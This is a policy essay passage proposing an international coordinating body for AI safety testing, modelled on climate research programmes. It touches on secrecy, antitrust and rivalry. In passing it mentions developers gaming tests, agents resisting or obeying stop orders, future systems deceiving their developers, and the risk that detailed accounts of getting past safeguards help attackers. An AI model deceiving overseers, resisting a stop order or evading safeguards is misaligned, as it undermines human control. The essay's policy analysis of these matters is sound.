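The European Union's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" methods to model risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on them. The paper compares two proposals, one that estimates the likelihood and harm of particular scenarios and one that uses a network of linked probabilities to set limits on acceptable risk. Before regulators choose between them, a coordinating body could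 ask several teams to apply both methods to the same case and publish the differences.

Casper and Mindermann argue that even competitors have a common interest in some safety research. Boeing and Airbus share safety information because an accident involving either company's aircraft harms confidence in flying. Some AI developers have expressed interest in working together. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that it was "always my dream" that developers would collaborate scientifically as human-level AI approached (quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

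A body with few powers may also attract governments that would refuse to join a stronger one. The United States voted against the UN panel but stayed in the network, and its institute hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026, the institute's parent agency, NIST (2026), said that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. China does not belong to the network, but Chinese companies and universities contributed to the Singapore Consensus. GARP similarly brought American and Soviet scientists together on a technical plan during the Cold War.

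Attending meetings is easier than sharing work, though. UK AISI does not name the United States among the participants in the network's third joint test.

The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects the premise that more research is what AI safety most needs. Its author believes the main obstacles are enforcement and political will, and wants a treaty with clear prohibitions, followed by an inspectorate. Casper and Mindermann partly agree, since they write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. A research programme would not make a careless company use those methods. But inspectors need reliable tests, and the WCRP's record suggests that a modest body can help scientists agree on how to measure things. A research programme and a treaty could therefore complement each other, unless governments used the programme as an excuse to postpone the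 treaty.

### Private models, secrecy and misuse

The most capable AI models belong to companies. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) warned that an international safety project might struggle to get enough access to these models. They also doubted that it was worth drawing safety researchers away from the companies, where researchers can influence the models directly.

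These objections apply more strongly to a body like CERN than to one like the WCRP. WCRP volunteers keep their jobs, and modelling centres run the common experiments on their own computers. Outside researchers can also study open-weight models, which Casper and Mindermann estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. But a climate centre loses little if its model does badly, whereas an AI company could lose customers. Independent institutes would therefore have to run part of each test themselves, as in the illustration. Companies could still refuse them the deeper access that some research requires, such as access to a model's internal calculations.

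Openness also carries risks. A detailed account of how evaluators got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same, and a test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Maas and Villalobos also report concerns that models could leak from an international project.

Several groups have considered sorting information by who may see it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories with other members of the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* describes a similar system that AI developers have discussed for biological tests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes blanket secrecy. It argues that when the American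 government classifies its evaluations of AI models, people worried about safety get no real assurance and others may suspect favouritism. It would withhold only the details that could help an attacker.

Selective disclosure is reasonable for most tests, but the field would lose some of the benefits of an open archive like CMIP's. For the most dangerous capabilities, only a few institutes could check an AI developer's results, and everyone else would have to trust those institutes.

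### Rivalry and antitrust law

Some safety research also makes AI models more useful, which gives companies and countries a reason to keep it to themselves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers adopted this method partly to make models better behaved, but it also improved their performance. A government might reasonably hesitate to help a rival with such work.

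Rival developers could start with subjects that reveal less to each other. Casper and Mindermann suggest standards for managing risk, some risk evaluations, and ways to verify that others are keeping their commitments. A trusted test may also help developers commercially, because doubts about the reliability and security of agents are discouraging customers from using them, and a company with a good score would want customers to believe it. Companies that expect poor scores have little reason to join, however, unless customers or regulators begin to ask why they haven't.

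Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks that a "CERN for AI" has made little progress mainly because nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and nations (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). A WCRP-style body would need a simpler plan, but its organisers would still have to show each company how the company would benefit.

Cooperation between competitors can also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements to fix prices or limit what companies sell. AI developers could therefore be sued over safety talks, especially if they discussed slowing down their work or holding back a model.

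A shared test carries less risk because it does not limit what companies develop or when they sell it. The risk would grow if the companies agreed among themselves to delay any model that failed. Government institutes could reduce the risk by running the meetings, keeping discussion of prices and release dates out of them, and leaving each company to decide what to do with its results. Clear guidance from regulators would also help, since even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against.

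### Disagreement about what the problems are

Kaushik and Korda, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, reject comparisons between AI safety and large scientific projects with a single goal. They write that in AI safety "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what the goal means and how to reach it. Other critics point out how little is settled. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay published by the OECD, adds that researchers have no widely accepted way to forecast AI over the long term.

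Climate scientists disagreed when they founded the WCRP, and CMIP has only ever required modellers to agree on the experiment, not on the answer. AI researchers who disagree about the risk of losing control of advanced systems can likewise agree on how to test whether an agent obeys an order to stop.

AI safety has no number comparable to climate sensitivity, the quantity on which climate scientists could focus much of their argument. Testing whether agents resist prompt injection, for example, reveals very little about whether a future system would deceive its developers. So a committee would have to run several unrelated sets of experiments, and researchers might ignore the committee if they thought it had chosen the wrong ones.

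Contributors to the Singapore Consensus agreed on a long list of priorities in seven policy areas, from child safety to loss of control. Agreeing that all of these matter is easier than deciding which should go unfunded, and the WCRP's leaders had the same difficulty with their latest white paper. A funder with 800 applications for 60 grants has to make that choice. The new body would probably influence research most by advising such funders, as the WCRP has tried to do with national agencies.

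*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, treats some of this variety as an advantage. Its author fears that governments or leading companies would impose one narrow goal and leave the field unprepared for unexpected dangers. The essay recommends starting with small collaborations between basic scientists, engineers and policymakers, which could later combine. This model is closer to the WCRP's core projects than to CERN, but the WCRP's experience shows that such groups are hard to close.

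### Ten-year plans and short-lived tests

The WCRP's current strategy covers ten years, and most of them had passed before it had an implementation plan. AI can change drastically in much less time. Casper and Mindermann report that new tests regularly become too easy to distinguish the best AI models, and that some developers game the tests. The Singapore Consensus revised its priorities after a year, making society's resilience a separate area because prevention alone had not stopped a growing number of incidents. A committee that built a ten-year plan around particular tests would probably have to replace the plan long before it ended.

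International institutions often develop slowly. Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 but took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Maas and Villalobos doubt that such a process would be fast enough for AI.

Shared methods are still worth having because a model's score depends partly on how evaluators set up the test. Rules for choosing and reporting the setup can remain valid after a particular test becomes too easy.

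A coordinating body could therefore keep its methods for years while replacing its tests every few months. The network's short history suggests this is possible. Its members completed three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, but took until July 2026 to finish their first written guide. They would probably keep up better by running frequent small tests and revising the guide after each one than by trying to agree on a complete set of rules first.
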